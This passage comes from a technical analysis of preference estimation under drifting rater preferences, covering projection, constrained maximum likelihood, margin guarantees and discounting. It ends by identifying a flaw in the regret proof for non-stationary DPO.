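‖θ̃ − θ*_T‖ in the norm of Σ̂ + λI ≤ (2/(τ²c)) (‖S_learn‖ + ‖S_track‖).

The right-hand side is the learning error plus the tracking error as Son and colleagues define them, which is why their definitions contain a factor of 2.

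In a linear model the factor 2 is unnecessary, because the projection finds the nearest point in a convex set, and that point is never further from any member of the set than the original was. In the logistic model, the values that g takes over Θ can form a non-convex set, where this guarantee fails. The factor 2 covers the worst case, but in practice the projection often reduces the error.

### Two norms for two errors

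This proof does not require preferences to stay fixed. But using the result requires bounds on S_learn and S_track in the same norm, and the bounds that existed when Faury and colleagues took up the problem used different norms. Let V = λI + Σ_s w_s x_s x_sᵀ, as in the linear formulas, and let Ṽ be the same matrix with the weights squared. The noise in g(θ̂) is a sum of terms w_s ε_s x_s. Its covariance contains the squared weights, so its natural norm uses Ṽ⁻¹. The bound on drift came from work on linear models, where researchers had bounded the Euclidean length of V⁻¹S_track, which is the norm of S_track weighted by V⁻².

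In a linear model without discounting, the noise norm measures data-weighted distance between parameters and the drift norm measures ordinary distance. The disc example showed that projecting in ordinary distance can increase the data-weighted error, and projecting in data-weighted distance can also increase the ordinary error. With the same information weights, let the true parameter be (0.8, 0.6) and the fit (0.9, 0.9). The data-weighted projection moves the fit to (0.45, 0.89), which raises the ordinary error from 0.32 to 0.45. Faury and colleagues therefore concluded that a projection in either norm would spoil the bound in the other, and that drift ruled out the simple projection.

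Their replacement has two steps. Around any parameter, they define a confidence region containing every parameter whose g-value is within β in the noise norm, where β is a high-probability limit on the noise. If preferences are fixed, the region around θ̂ very probably contains the true parameter, so it overlaps Θ. Under drift, it very probably contains the noise-free estimate θ̄ instead. Since θ̄ can itself lie outside Θ, the region may miss Θ entirely. The learner therefore does the following:

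1. Among all parameters whose confidence regions overlap Θ, find the one closest to θ̂ in the drift norm. Call it θᵖ.
2. Choose any point in the overlap between Θ and the region around θᵖ. This is θ̃.

The proof charges the first move to the tracking error and the second to the learning error. The second move is at most β by construction. To limit the first, Faury and colleagues imagine the estimate θ′ that the learner would have obtained from the same noise if preferences had always been as they are now. In the earlier one-pair example, the observed share for A was 0.650, the noise-free share 0.561 and the present share 0.700. Noise had added 0.089, so θ′ corresponds to a share of 0.789. In general,

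g(θ′) = g(θ*_T) + g(θ̂) − g(θ̄).

θ′ differs from θ*_T only by noise, so the region around θ′ very probably contains θ*_T and overlaps Θ. This makes θ′ a candidate in the first step. Its distance from θ̂ is the size of g(θ̄) − g(θ*_T), which is the tracking sum. The closest candidate, θᵖ, is no further from θ̂ than θ′ is, so the first move is no larger than the tracking error.

The first step is awkward to carry out, because merely checking whether a region overlaps Θ requires solving a non-convex problem. Faury and colleagues show that a single minimisation gives the same result. The learner minimises

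g(θ) + βṼ^(1/2)η − g(θ̂)

in the drift norm, over all θ in Θ and all vectors η of length at most 1. The extra vector η absorbs any difference small enough for noise to explain, and only the rest counts as distance. They consider the cost comparable to that of the original projection, although there are now 2d unknowns instead of d.

The drift norm has another drawback. Inside Θ, the matrix G from the mean value theorem is at least cV, but using V⁻² requires G² to be at least c²V², and squaring does not always preserve inequalities between matrices. For example, [2, 1; 1, 1] minus [1, 0; 0, 0] is positive semi-definite, but the difference of their squares, [4, 3; 3, 2], has a negative determinant. If all feature vectors lie along fixed perpendicular axes, G and V commute and the squared inequality holds. For general features, the tracking bound of Faury and colleagues has an extra factor of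 √(1 + L²/(λ(1 − γ))), which is about 10 when γ = 0.99 and L and λ equal 1.

### One norm for both errors

Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by bounding both sums in the norm of V⁻¹.

For the noise, they split each weight evenly between the feature vector and the noise, which become √w_s x_s and √w_s ε_s. This leaves their products unchanged and gives the rescaled vectors the data matrix V. Since no weight exceeds 1, the rescaled noise is no larger than the original, so the standard inequality for undiscounted data applies. The resulting bound is slightly loose. With one pair and a long record, the variance of the noise sum is only 1/(1 + γ) of what the inequality allows for, so the bound overstates the standard deviation by a factor of up to √2.

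The proof bounds the drift by telescoping as usual, which leaves the sum of w_s‖x_s‖ over the observations before each move to be bounded, with ‖x_s‖ measured by V⁻¹. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the total weight before the move times the square root of Σ_s w_s x_s·V⁻¹x_s. The second factor is at most √d because this last sum equals the sum of at most d eigenvalues, none larger than 1.

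Because both bounds are in the same norm, the factor-of-two proof applies to the total error, and the projection of Filippi and colleagues works under drift. The apparent obstacle came from how earlier proofs measured the effect of drift. Wang and colleagues swap the labels for the noise and drift terms when they restate the two-step proof in their appendix.

The version for self-concordant models weights each comparison by the slope at the candidate θ, so the norm changes from one candidate to the next. The true parameter is still a candidate, but comparing norms at different parameters multiplies the earlier factor of 2 by √(1 + 2W) when L = 1. At W = 2 the result is about 4.5, which partly offsets the better dependence on c.

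### The bound for a single step

For the simple projection, Wang and colleagues bound the error in the predicted probability for any feature vector x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|σ(x·θ̃) − σ(x·θ*_T)| ≤ (2k/c) (D + β‖x‖), where

D = kL²√(d/λ) Σ_p √(Σ_(s≤p) w_s) ‖θ*_p − θ*_(p+1)‖,

β = √λ cW + R√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + L² Σ_s w_s/(λd))).

Here ‖x‖ is √(x·V⁻¹x), which is small when the data contain a lot of information about the direction x. The 2 comes from the projection, and the largest slope, k = 1/4, converts the error in θ into an error in probability. D is the contribution of drift. The first term in β comes from the ridge penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The second comes from label noise, where R is 1/2 for yes-or-no labels.

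The bound is much larger than typical errors. In the one-pair example with one vote per step, drift of 0.01 per step, γ = 0.954, W = 2, λ = L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise part is about 1.7 and the drift part about 2.4, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The typical error near θ = 0 is about 0.1. Much of the drift part comes from the last line of the proof, which replaces ‖x‖, here 0.21, with its largest possible value of 1. Without that step the drift part would be 0.5. The bound is useful for comparing methods and choosing γ, but it is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how far to trust a particular prediction.

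### Fitting inside the set from the start

A learner can also minimise the loss over Θ alone, rather than fit first and project afterwards. This is constrained maximum likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues use in their offline theory for fixed preferences. In a linear model, it gives the same answer as the data-weighted projection. With one pair of responses, it also returns W whenever the unconstrained estimate is above W. With several features and logistic labels, constrained maximum likelihood and the data-weighted projection can give different answers.

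A short argument shows that the constrained fit, θ_Θ, also tolerates drift. The gradient of the loss at θ is g(θ) − g(θ̂). At the constrained minimum, moving towards another point of Θ cannot lower the loss to first order, and θ*_T is such a point. Therefore

(g(θ_Θ) − g(θ̂))·(θ*_T − θ_Θ) ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

(g(θ_Θ) − g(θ*_T))·(θ_Θ − θ*_T) ≤ (g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T))·(θ_Θ − θ*_T).

Let D_Θ be the data-weighted distance between θ_Θ and θ*_T. Both points lie in Θ, so the left-hand side is at least τ²c·D_Θ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right-hand side is at most ‖S_learn + S_track‖·D_Θ. Dividing by D_Θ gives

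D_Θ ≤ ‖S_learn + S_track‖/(τ²c),

half the bound for the projected estimate.

The constrained fit is also easier to compute. The loss and the ball are both convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The solver can take ordinary gradient steps and shrink θ back to length W whenever a step leaves the ball. The same shrinking failed in the disc example, where it was applied once, at the end. If gradient steps follow the shrinking, they restore the second coordinate, and θ converges to (0.51, 0.86).

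The projection's objective, ‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖, is not convex in general. With a ridge penalty, no interior point of Θ can be a false minimum, because the objective's slope vanishes only at θ̂. False minima can still occur on the boundary. The learner knows the distance m that the solver reached, so the triangle inequality bounds the error in g by m + ‖S_learn + S_track‖, even if a better point exists.

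The projection can also need too much memory, because it uses the inverse of a d × d matrix. This is manageable for a log-linear policy with a few thousand features, but for all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Son and colleagues train language models with a loss that contains neither a projection nor a constraint. Their regret theorem describes θ̃ as the parameter in Θ that minimises the penalised loss. Taken literally, this description refers to the constrained fit, but the factor 2 in their error terms comes from the projection.

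### The bias of a hard boundary

Forcing an estimate into Θ biases it inward when the true value is near the boundary. For example, if the true value is the upper limit W, noise can lower the estimate but can't raise it above W, so the errors don't average to zero.

In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) study this effect in the basic Bradley–Terry model with fixed scores. They compare each pair of d items m times and restrict every score to the interval from −B to B. In a simulation with 25 items, scores evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair, the constrained fit underestimated the best items and overestimated the worst. The bias was largest next to the boundary. They regard this as a question of fairness, because such a rating system consistently underrates the strongest players.

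The worst bias is provably at least a constant times 1/√(dm). Noise in a single score is of the same order, so the bias does not become negligible relative to the noise as comparisons accumulate. Stretching the limit from B to any fixed A > B reduces the bias to at most a constant times (log d + log m)/(dm), and the mean squared error keeps its optimal rate. Removing the limit altogether would allow infinite scores again. In the simulation, stretching the limit from 1 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias.

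The one-pair example shows the same pattern. Let the true log-odds be 2.

| Votes | Average error with a limit of 2 | Average error with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.11 | +0.04 |
| 10,000 | −0.012 | +0.0004 |

The small positive errors are the usual effect of the logistic function's curvature.

Stretching Θ, like any enlargement of it, increases 1/c, which goes from 9.5 to 22 when the limit rises from 2 to 3. A smaller stretch increases 1/c less, but it removes most of the bias only once the noise is small compared with A − B. Wang, Shah and Ravi prove their result for large samples, where the stretched fit and the unrestricted fit almost always coincide. A learner that discounts old data may never have an effective sample that large. With γ = 0.954 and one vote per step, the fit stays about as noisy as one based on 42 votes however long the record becomes, so a hard limit at the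 true value causes a larger bias than in the 100-vote row.

### Errors that remain inside the set

A projection or constraint uses only the fact that the true parameter lies in Θ, so it cannot correct a wrong estimate that is already inside. In the example where preferences for A rose from 30% to 70% ten steps ago, the noise-free estimate was 0.243 and the true value was 0.847. Both are well within a limit of 2, so projection does not change the tracking error. It also does not reduce the error from noise when the noisy estimate stays inside Θ.

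Even when the estimate starts far outside the set, bringing it back can leave most of the error that matters for predictions. In the example with nearly parallel features, the true parameter moved from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and the fit was (1, −19.9). If the earlier and later comparisons have equal weight, restricting the fit to the unit ball gives about (0.05, −1.00). Its ordinary distance from the current true parameter falls from 20 to about 1.5, but the data-weighted error, based on the predicted log-odds for the two kinds of comparison, falls only from 2 to 1.4. For the recent kind, raters choose the first response 27% of the time, which the original fit predicted exactly, while the restricted fit predicts 49%. For the older kind, the current probability is also 27%, and the prediction improves from 73% to 51%. The constraint removes the very large weight on the second feature, but the old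 and new labels still contradict each other, so the best compromise within the ball predicts nearly even odds for both kinds.

If the assumption that Θ contains the true parameter is false, projecting the estimate into Θ causes an error. Suppose raters choose A 95% of the time, so the true log-odds are 2.94, but the developer has set W = 2. The factor-of-two proof then fails because the true parameter is not a candidate in the minimisation. With enough votes, the raw fit would converge to 95%, but the projected fit would stay at 88%.

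## When is the estimate guaranteed to stay inside?

If θ̂ is certain to lie in Θ, the learner can skip the projection, which removes the factor of 2 from the error bound. Son and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee this because of the learning and tracking errors. They are right under their assumptions, because θ*_T may lie on the boundary, where noise alone puts the estimate outside Θ about half the time. A guarantee requires either a penalty strong enough to keep every possible estimate in Θ, or a true parameter some distance from the boundary and enough data.

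These guarantees differ in strength. Some are certain, meaning they hold for every dataset. A high-probability guarantee holds at a stated sample size, except with a stated small probability. An asymptotic guarantee means only that the probability of failure tends to zero as the sample size grows.

### A penalty strong enough for any labels

The ridge penalty can provide a certain guarantee. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, so θ_ref = 0. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for every comparison, and the loss is w̄ log 2, where w̄ is the mean discount weight. The loss at θ̂ is no higher, because θ̂ minimises it, and the part of the loss that comes from the data is never negative. The penalty at θ̂ is therefore at most w̄ log 2:

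(λcτ²/2)‖θ̂‖² ≤ w̄ log 2, so ‖θ̂‖² ≤ 2w̄ log 2/(λcτ²).

If θ_ref is not zero, making the same comparison at θ_ref adds ‖θ_ref‖² to the right-hand side. The argument does not depend on where the labels came from, so the bound holds under any drift and even if every rater chooses the same response.

A penalty large enough to guarantee that the estimate stays inside Θ also pulls it strongly towards zero. In the one-pair example with W = 3 and no discounting, the bound guarantees that θ̂ stays inside Θ only if λcτ² is at least 0.154. If λcτ² equals 0.154 and the true value is 2, the fit to unlimited data solves σ(θ) + 0.154θ = σ(2), which gives θ = 0.99. The fitted model then predicts that 73% of raters prefer A, when 88% do. Discounting reduces w̄, so a weaker penalty is enough, but it reduces the influence of the data in the same proportion, so the pull towards zero is just as strong.

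A better proof makes the guarantee cheaper. The gradient at θ̂ is zero, and multiplying it by θ̂ gives

λcτ²‖θ̂‖² = (1/n) Σ_i w_i (o_i − σ(u_i)) u_i, with u_i = τ z_i·θ̂.

Whichever response the rater chose, (o_i − σ(u_i))u_i is at most 0.279, so ‖θ̂‖² ≤ 0.279w̄/(λcτ²), about a fifth of the earlier limit. For W = 3, a penalty of 0.031 is now enough to keep the estimate inside, and the fit to unlimited data is 1.60. With one pair, the worst case is a unanimous vote, which requires a penalty of 0.016 and gives a fit of 1.76.

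Even this is far stronger than the theoretically recommended penalty. Son and colleagues obtain their regret rate with λ of order d/n, which vanishes as data accumulate. With λ = 1/n, one vote per step, γ = 0.954, W = 2 and a long record, the sharper bound guarantees only that |θ̂| is at most 7.6, so the estimate stays finite but may leave Θ.

### A margin inside the boundary

Suppose instead that θ*_T lies at least m inside the boundary, so ‖θ*_T‖ ≤ W − m. Suppose also that the loss ℓ has curvature at least μ in every direction at all points within distance m of θ*_T. If the gradient of ℓ at θ*_T has norm less than μm/2, then θ̂ lies in Θ.

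To prove this, take any θ at distance exactly m from θ*_T. The curvature gives

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ*_T) − m‖∇ℓ(θ*_T)‖ + μm²/2.

If the gradient's norm is less than μm/2, the right-hand side exceeds ℓ(θ*_T), so the loss is higher everywhere on this sphere than at its centre. If θ̂ were outside the sphere, the segment from θ*_T to θ̂ would cross it. Because the loss is convex, its value at the crossing could not exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, which is ℓ(θ*_T). This is a contradiction, so θ̂ lies within m of θ*_T and therefore in Θ.

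Comparing slopes instead of values doubles the gradient norm that the condition allows. The outward slope of the loss is at least μm − ‖∇ℓ(θ*_T)‖ everywhere on the sphere. If this bound is positive, the loss keeps rising beyond the sphere because it is convex, so the estimate is guaranteed to stay inside when ‖∇ℓ(θ*_T)‖ < μm.

The gradient at θ*_T equals g(θ*_T) − g(θ̂), which is −(S_learn + S_track). The condition is therefore

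‖S_learn + S_track‖ < μm.

The drift and noise sums sometimes cancel, but we can't rely on that, so the estimate is guaranteed to stay inside only if their lengths add up to less than μm. A larger drift sum therefore leaves less room for noise.

The curvature μ depends on coverage as well as on the logistic curve. In the example with nearly parallel features, the directions of the two kinds of comparison differ by about six degrees. With equal weights and no penalty, the curvature in the least informative direction is at most 0.0006, and the tracking sum has length 0.23. Even if Θ were large enough to leave a margin of 1, the gradient would be about 370 times too long for the guarantee to hold. The fit ends up 20 away from the true parameter.

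### How much data the margin requires

In the one-pair example with fixed preferences and no penalty, let Θ be the interval from −3 to 3 and let the true value be 2. The margin m is then 1, and μ, the smallest slope of the logistic function between 1 and 3, is 0.045. The length of the gradient at the true value is the gap between the observed and true shares of votes for A, so the condition with μm/2 requires this gap to be less than 0.023. By the normal approximation, that takes about 790 comparisons for 95% confidence.

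This is far more than the learner needs. In practice, the estimate leaves Θ only if the observed share exceeds 95.3%. The chance of that after about 55 comparisons is 5% under the normal approximation. The exact chance at 55 is 3%.

Self-concordance closes much of the gap. Because moving the log-odds by r reduces the slope by at most a factor of e^r, the proof can start from the slope at the true parameter instead of using the smallest slope throughout. Let μ* be the smallest curvature of the loss at θ*_T itself. Adding up the curvature along a path of length m turns the condition into

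‖S_learn + S_track‖ < μ*(1 − e^(−2τLm))/(2τL).

For a single pair, with 2τL replaced by 1, the allowance is 0.105 × 0.632 = 0.066. The table compares the arguments. Its last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every sample size, so its entries are high-probability guarantees. The normal approximation is accurate only in large samples.

| Argument | Gap in share allowed | Comparisons for 95%, normal approximation | Comparisons for 95%, Hoeffding |
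|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, comparing values | 0.023 | 790 | 3,600 |
| Margin, comparing slopes | 0.045 | 200 | 900 |
| Margin with self-concordance | 0.066 | 92 | 420 |
| Direct calculation, upward gap only | 0.072 | 55 | 290 |

With many features, the margin condition is stricter still, because it treats errors in all directions alike. In the earlier example with 100 features, Θ had radius 1 and the true parameter had length 0.9. If we compare slopes, meeting the condition with 95% confidence takes about 5 million comparisons. About 420,000 are enough to keep the estimate inside Θ with the same probability, since most of the error is at right angles to the true parameter.

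*Self-concordance also makes Θ less important.* As m grows, the allowance rises towards μ*/(2τL), and μ* depends only on slopes at the true parameter. Once the gradient is below that limit, the proof bounds the distance from θ̂ to θ*_T without using the radius of Θ. *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) develops this idea for estimators that minimise an average loss. It proves that, inside a small ellipsoid, the curvature stays close to its value at the true parameter. The ellipsoid is narrowest in the directions where the loss curves most.

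For logistic regression with Gaussian features, the constant that accounts for flatness then grows like the cube of the spread of the true log-odds, instead of exponentially, because even when many comparisons are lopsided, some are close to even and still informative. If the features have unit variance and the true parameter has length 8, about a third of comparisons have log-odds beyond ±8, where the slope is below 0.0004, but the average curvature in the flattest direction is still about 0.0023.

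### What drift does to the margin

Self-concordance is a property of the logistic function, so it holds even when preferences change. The tracking sum still takes up part of the allowance. Suppose the one-pair parameter drifts steadily and raters cast one vote per step. With the allowance of 0.045, a value of γ can satisfy the condition at 95% confidence only if the drift is slower than about 0.0006 per step. Self-concordance raises this limit to about 0.002. At 0.01 per step, the rate in the earlier example, no γ satisfies the condition even with self-concordance.

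The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimate may still stay in Θ at 0.01 per step. With a single pair, drift alone never takes it outside. The condition is stricter than it needs to be because it treats a harmless lag towards zero as a push towards the boundary.

Discounting also removes the asymptotic guarantee. Without discounting, the probability that the estimate leaves Θ tends to zero when preferences are fixed, the margin is positive, coverage is good and the penalty fades. With γ fixed at 0.954, a constant true value of 2 and W = 3, the chance that the estimate is outside Θ stays at about 6% however long the record becomes.

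*Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) studies learners that discard or discount old data. Wang and colleagues report that its analysis covers only abrupt changes, because the usual way of bounding the tracking error failed under gradual drift. Their own analysis covers gradual drift, but it uses self-concordance to improve the constants rather than to avoid the projection.

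### Exploring at random first

A learner that chooses its own data can get good coverage by choosing at random for a while. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, use such a phase to avoid the projection, which they consider computationally demanding. Their learner then estimates the true parameter, which is fixed, by maximum likelihood with no penalty or constraint.

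Their proof is a margin argument with m = 1. Let V be the sum of x_s x_sᵀ over the vectors chosen so far, let v_min be its smallest eigenvalue, and let c₁ be the smallest slope over all parameters within distance 1 of θ*. For any parameter at distance 1, the data-weighted gap between its g-value and that of θ* is at least c₁√v_min. With probability at least 1 − δ, the noise sum is at most 2√(d + log(1/δ)) for yes-or-no labels. The estimate therefore lies within distance 1 of θ* once

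v_min ≥ 4(d + log(1/δ))/c₁².

If θ* is less than 1 from the boundary of Θ, the estimate may still leave Θ. The proof remains valid because c₁ covers the whole neighbourhood of θ*, including any part outside Θ.

For the pair with a true value of 2, this takes about 7,800 comparisons at 95% confidence, against 420 in the table. With ten features, the same c₁ and vectors of length 1, it takes at least 255,000, because each comparison adds only 1 to the sum of the ten eigenvalues. Li, Lu and Zhou also prove a sharper bound on the error in each direction, but its condition on v_min would require about 7.7 million comparisons of the single pair.

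Li, Lu and Zhou's main regret theorem for the simpler of their two algorithms uses a much shorter exploration phase, which ensures only that v_min is at least 1. With the single pair, v_min reaches 1 after one vote, when the fit is still infinite. Yet the proof uses an inequality that holds only within distance 1 of θ*. To obtain the guarantee, the learner has to keep exploring until v_min reaches the larger value. Li, Lu and Zhou suggest that a penalty could replace the random phase to make V invertible, but an invertible V does not guarantee that the estimate is near θ* either.

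A single exploration phase is not enough under drift. If the learner discounts older data, the random comparisons lose their weight, so it would have to repeat them. In one dimension, the discounted v_min also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so reaching 7,800 would take a γ of about 0.9999. The data would then have a mean age of thousands of steps, and the proof has no term for the resulting tracking error.

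### Bounding every score separately

When each response has its own score, as in the basic Bradley–Terry model, researchers can bound the error in every score at once. In *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) consider d items with fixed scores. Each pair has the same chance of entering the dataset, and raters compare every selected pair equally often. The fit uses a ridge penalty but doesn't limit the scores. If each item takes part in about N comparisons and the true scores span a fixed range, the largest error in any score is at most a constant times √((log d)/N), except with probability of order d^(−5). Each item also needs on the order of log d different opponents, because with fewer, some item would probably have none.

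A heuristic calculation by Chen, Fan and colleagues suggests why no single score goes badly wrong. Each gradient step towards the fit shrinks an item's own error and adds roughly 1/d of every other item's error, plus some noise, so the error spreads over all the items.

The result works better for a box, in which each score has its own limit, than for a ball. The estimate stays inside the box if every true score is further from its limit than the bound on the error. In a ball, small errors in many scores add up, as in the example with 100 features. The box is also more useful for Bradley–Terry scores. The log-odds are the difference between two scores, so limiting each score directly limits how flat the logistic curve can get.

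One of their simulations has 200 items and compares a quarter of all pairs, 20 times each. With their choice of penalty, the sharper penalty bound guarantees only that the vector of fitted scores has a length of at most 14. The high-probability bound limits the error in each score to a constant times 0.07. This is far more informative about the fit, but it relies on the random design and fixed preferences.

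When scores span a wide range R, the bound contains an extra factor of e^(2R), which is 55 for R = 2 and about 9 million for R = 8. The bound therefore again grows exponentially as preferences become more lopsided. The simulations of the estimation error do not test wide ranges. They draw e^score between 0.5 and 1, so no item beats another more than 67% of the time.

Chen, Fan and colleagues needed the penalty for their proof and left open whether the fit itself needs it. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020) later analysed the maximum-likelihood fit without a penalty in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*. They proved that its mistakes in identifying the top k items become rarer at the fastest rate any method can achieve.

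Both papers assume fixed scores, and drift can break the coordinate-wise guarantee even without noise. Suppose every true score always lies between −1 and 1. Raters first compare A with B, when the scores of A, B and C are (1, −1, 0). The scores then change to (0, 1, −1), and raters compare B with C. Each comparison shows a gap of 2, so the unpenalised fit is (2, 0, −2). It predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, although the true figure was 73% both before and after the change. If ten items form such a chain, the fitted scores run from 9 to −9. Comparing all pairs throughout the period would keep the noise-free fit close to an average of the past scores.

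## What has been proved and measured for preference optimisation under drift?

Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO, which is ordinary DPO with the discounted loss. It adds one number, γ, to an existing training program and requires a date for every comparison. Their summary for general readers gives the example of a question about how well language models solve mathematics problems, which called for different answers in 2020 and 2025. One limit of using a single discount factor is that the method discounts raters' 2020 judgements of grammar, which are probably still valid, as heavily as their judgements about language models from the same year.

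### The theorem

The theorem covers log-linear policies fitted once to a finished dataset. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for step T minus that of the trained policy. The best policy maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, but regret compares expected reward alone, so a policy that exaggerates a correct preference can have negative regret.

The first part of the theorem bounds the error of the projected estimate θ̃. With probability at least 1 − δ,

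‖θ̃ − θ*_T‖ ≤ 2√λW + (2C₁/(τc))√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + (16L(k/c)m̄/(T(1 − γ)^(3/2)))√(dm̄/n)·B_T,

where C₁ is an unspecified constant, k is the largest slope of the logistic function, and m̄ is the largest number of comparisons at any step. The first term comes from the ridge penalty and the second from label noise, and together they bound the learning error. The third bounds the tracking error.

The distance on the left is weighted by the data through the matrix Σ̂ + λI. The sum in Σ̂ is discounted but divided by the undiscounted n, so Σ̂ shrinks roughly like 1/(T(1 − γ)). The same error in θ therefore gives a smaller distance when γ is lower. To offset this, the regret bound multiplies every term by a factor proportional to √(T(1 − γ)). With m comparisons at every step, the noise term then becomes about √(d(1 − γ)/m). This is the usual error for d parameters and m/(1 − γ) comparisons, which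 is roughly the number that still carry weight after discounting.

For the discount factor, Son and colleagues choose

γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)),

and conclude that regret is at most of order d√B_T·n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. At this rate, halving the regret takes 16 times as many comparisons. The usual rate for fixed preferences is n^(−1/2), which takes four times as many. The theorem's full formula returns to n^(−1/2) when the drift becomes negligible. Son and colleagues compare their rate with the n^(−1/4) that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues obtained for fixed preferences when labels are flipped at a known rate.

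The rate applies when the total drift B_T stays fixed as the record grows, so the average drift per step falls. If preferences instead drift at a constant speed, B_T grows in proportion to T, the formula gives a constant γ, and the contributions of noise and drift both level off above zero.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The bounds W on the parameters and L on the features enter all three terms. W limits the pull of the ridge penalty, L limits how much a move in θ can change the log-odds, and together they determine the curvature constant c. Language-model training usually changes the features too, so the same distance in θ can have a different effect on the log-odds from one training step to the next.

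The estimation bound holds for any γ, so the learner needs to know B_T only to choose γ. For a language model, γ is hard to choose even roughly. The last layer of a seven-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 features. With that many features, 100 past steps and B_T = 1, the formula gives γ = 0.998, and the oldest comparison keeps 86% of the weight of the newest. B_T would have to be about 1,000 for the formula to give 0.95, the value used in some of the experiments. The formula also depends on the scale of θ*. The same change in rewards moves θ* ten times as far at τ = 0.1 as at τ = 1, which makes 1 − γ about three times larger.

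Online theory often assumes a known budget too. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) uses one to get regret that depends on T and the distance moved at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for linear models whose available actions change each round. The corrected proofs for discounting and restarts gave a worse rate. The paper credits Wei and Luo (2021) with a general method that gets near-optimal regret without knowing the budget. But an offline learner gets no feedback from step T, so it can't adjust to new rewards as an online learner can.

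Feature coverage requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction of feature space. The proof needs this because the data limit the error on responses like those of the reference policy, while regret depends on the responses of the trained policy. The regret bound contains √κ, where κ compares how much the features vary under the two policies. Suppose one feature marks a type of response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses and the trained policy gives half the time. The variance of that feature differs by a factor of 2,500, which multiplies the regret bound by 50. Language models are trained to make some rare responses common, so κ is likely to be large.

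Full coverage also makes the sum-to-zero constraint unnecessary. The constraint is needed in the basic Bradley–Terry model, but coverage fails there because the features do not vary along the all-ones direction. The two assumptions are compatible if coverage is required only along directions whose coordinates sum to zero. A smaller error in the preprint of May 2025 is that it at one point uses the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance where only the smallest is justified, so the resulting condition on the amount of data is too weak.

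Coverage in time requires between m and m̄ comparisons at every step before T, which limits how much information discounting removes. If every comparison came from the oldest of 100 steps, γ = 0.95 would cut the information by a factor of about 170. With equal numbers of comparisons at every step, the factor is 5. Companies often collect comparisons in batches, with gaps between them. They could count each batch as one step, but preferences may then change much more in a step. The assumption that prompts always come from the same distribution is also doubtful when people ask about current events.

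### A jump at the last step

No method can predict a jump that happens after the last label, so such a jump provides a simple test of the theorem. The test uses four responses with features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a uniform reference policy and τ = 1. The true parameter is (0, 0) up to step T − 1, so raters are evenly split on every pair. At step T it jumps by a distance of 1, to either (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71). One rater judges one randomly drawn pair per step. All the theorem's assumptions hold, with W = L = B_T = 1.

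Under the first jump, two of the responses have a reward of 0.71 and the other two have a reward of −0.71. Under the second jump, these rewards are reversed. The best policy has an average reward of 0.43 in either case. Any policy's average reward under one jump is the negative of its average reward under the other, so its two regrets add up to 0.86, and at least one of them is 0.43 or more, however long the record. But the theorem's regret bound tends to zero as T grows, so the theorem is false for large T.

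The third term has explicit constants, so we can also compare it directly with the tracking error it is supposed to bound. The table uses the recommended γ and replaces the random mixture of pairs with its average.

| T | γ | Tracking error | Stated bound on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.929 | 1.54 | 2.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9993 | 0.15 | 0.003 |

The tracking error falls only because the data-weighted norm shrinks; the noise-free estimate stays at a distance of 1 from the true parameter throughout. The stated bound drops below the tracking error at about 350 steps. With 20 comparisons per step, it would do so only at about 138,000 steps, because the preprint multiplies the drift term by an unnecessary factor of m̄. It counts each parameter move once for every comparison in a step, although the parameter moves only once per step.

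### The step that fails

The preprint's proof begins correctly, with the telescoping argument of Wang and colleagues. Apart from a factor common to all moves, a move's influence at time T is γ^(a/2), where a is the number of steps of data that follow it. A move between T − 1 and T has a = 0, so its influence is 1.

The proof then writes the bound at time T as the average of T identical copies of itself, and replaces each copy with the influence the move would have had at a different time. This is correct for regret summed over all rounds, but not for an offline fit, which is evaluated only at time T, when a late jump has its full influence. For the latest move, the inequality in the proof holds only when T ≤ 2.

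The printed inequality leaves out the lengths of the moves. It is true for long records, because it concerns only the average influence of a move. The proof then puts the lengths back in as if the inequality held for each move separately, which gives every move an influence of 4/(T(1 − γ)), about twice the average. In the example, this is 0.057 at T = 10,000, while the real influence of the jump is 1.

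This also explains why drift, oddly, appears to become unimportant in long records. Multiplying out the regret bound gives a noise term of order n^(−1/4) and a drift term of only order n^(−1/2). The proceedings page for the paper by Son and colleagues lists no correction.

### Two ways to restore the result

One remedy is to assume that the drift is spread evenly, so that no step moves the parameter by more than about B_T/T. Then only the average influence matters, and the stated rate holds, though a different γ would improve it. Under this assumption, the noise part of the regret is proportional to √(1 − γ) and the drift part to B_T/(T(1 − γ)). Balancing them gives 1 − γ of order (B_T/T)^(2/3) and regret of order n^(−1/3), the same cube-root law as in the one-pair example. The published formula discounts more than this in long records.

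The other remedy keeps arbitrary drift and stops the proof before the faulty step. The tracking error is then at most

4L(k/c)√(dm̄/(n(1 − γ))) Σ_t γ^((T − 1 − t)/2) ‖θ*_(t+1) − θ*_t‖.

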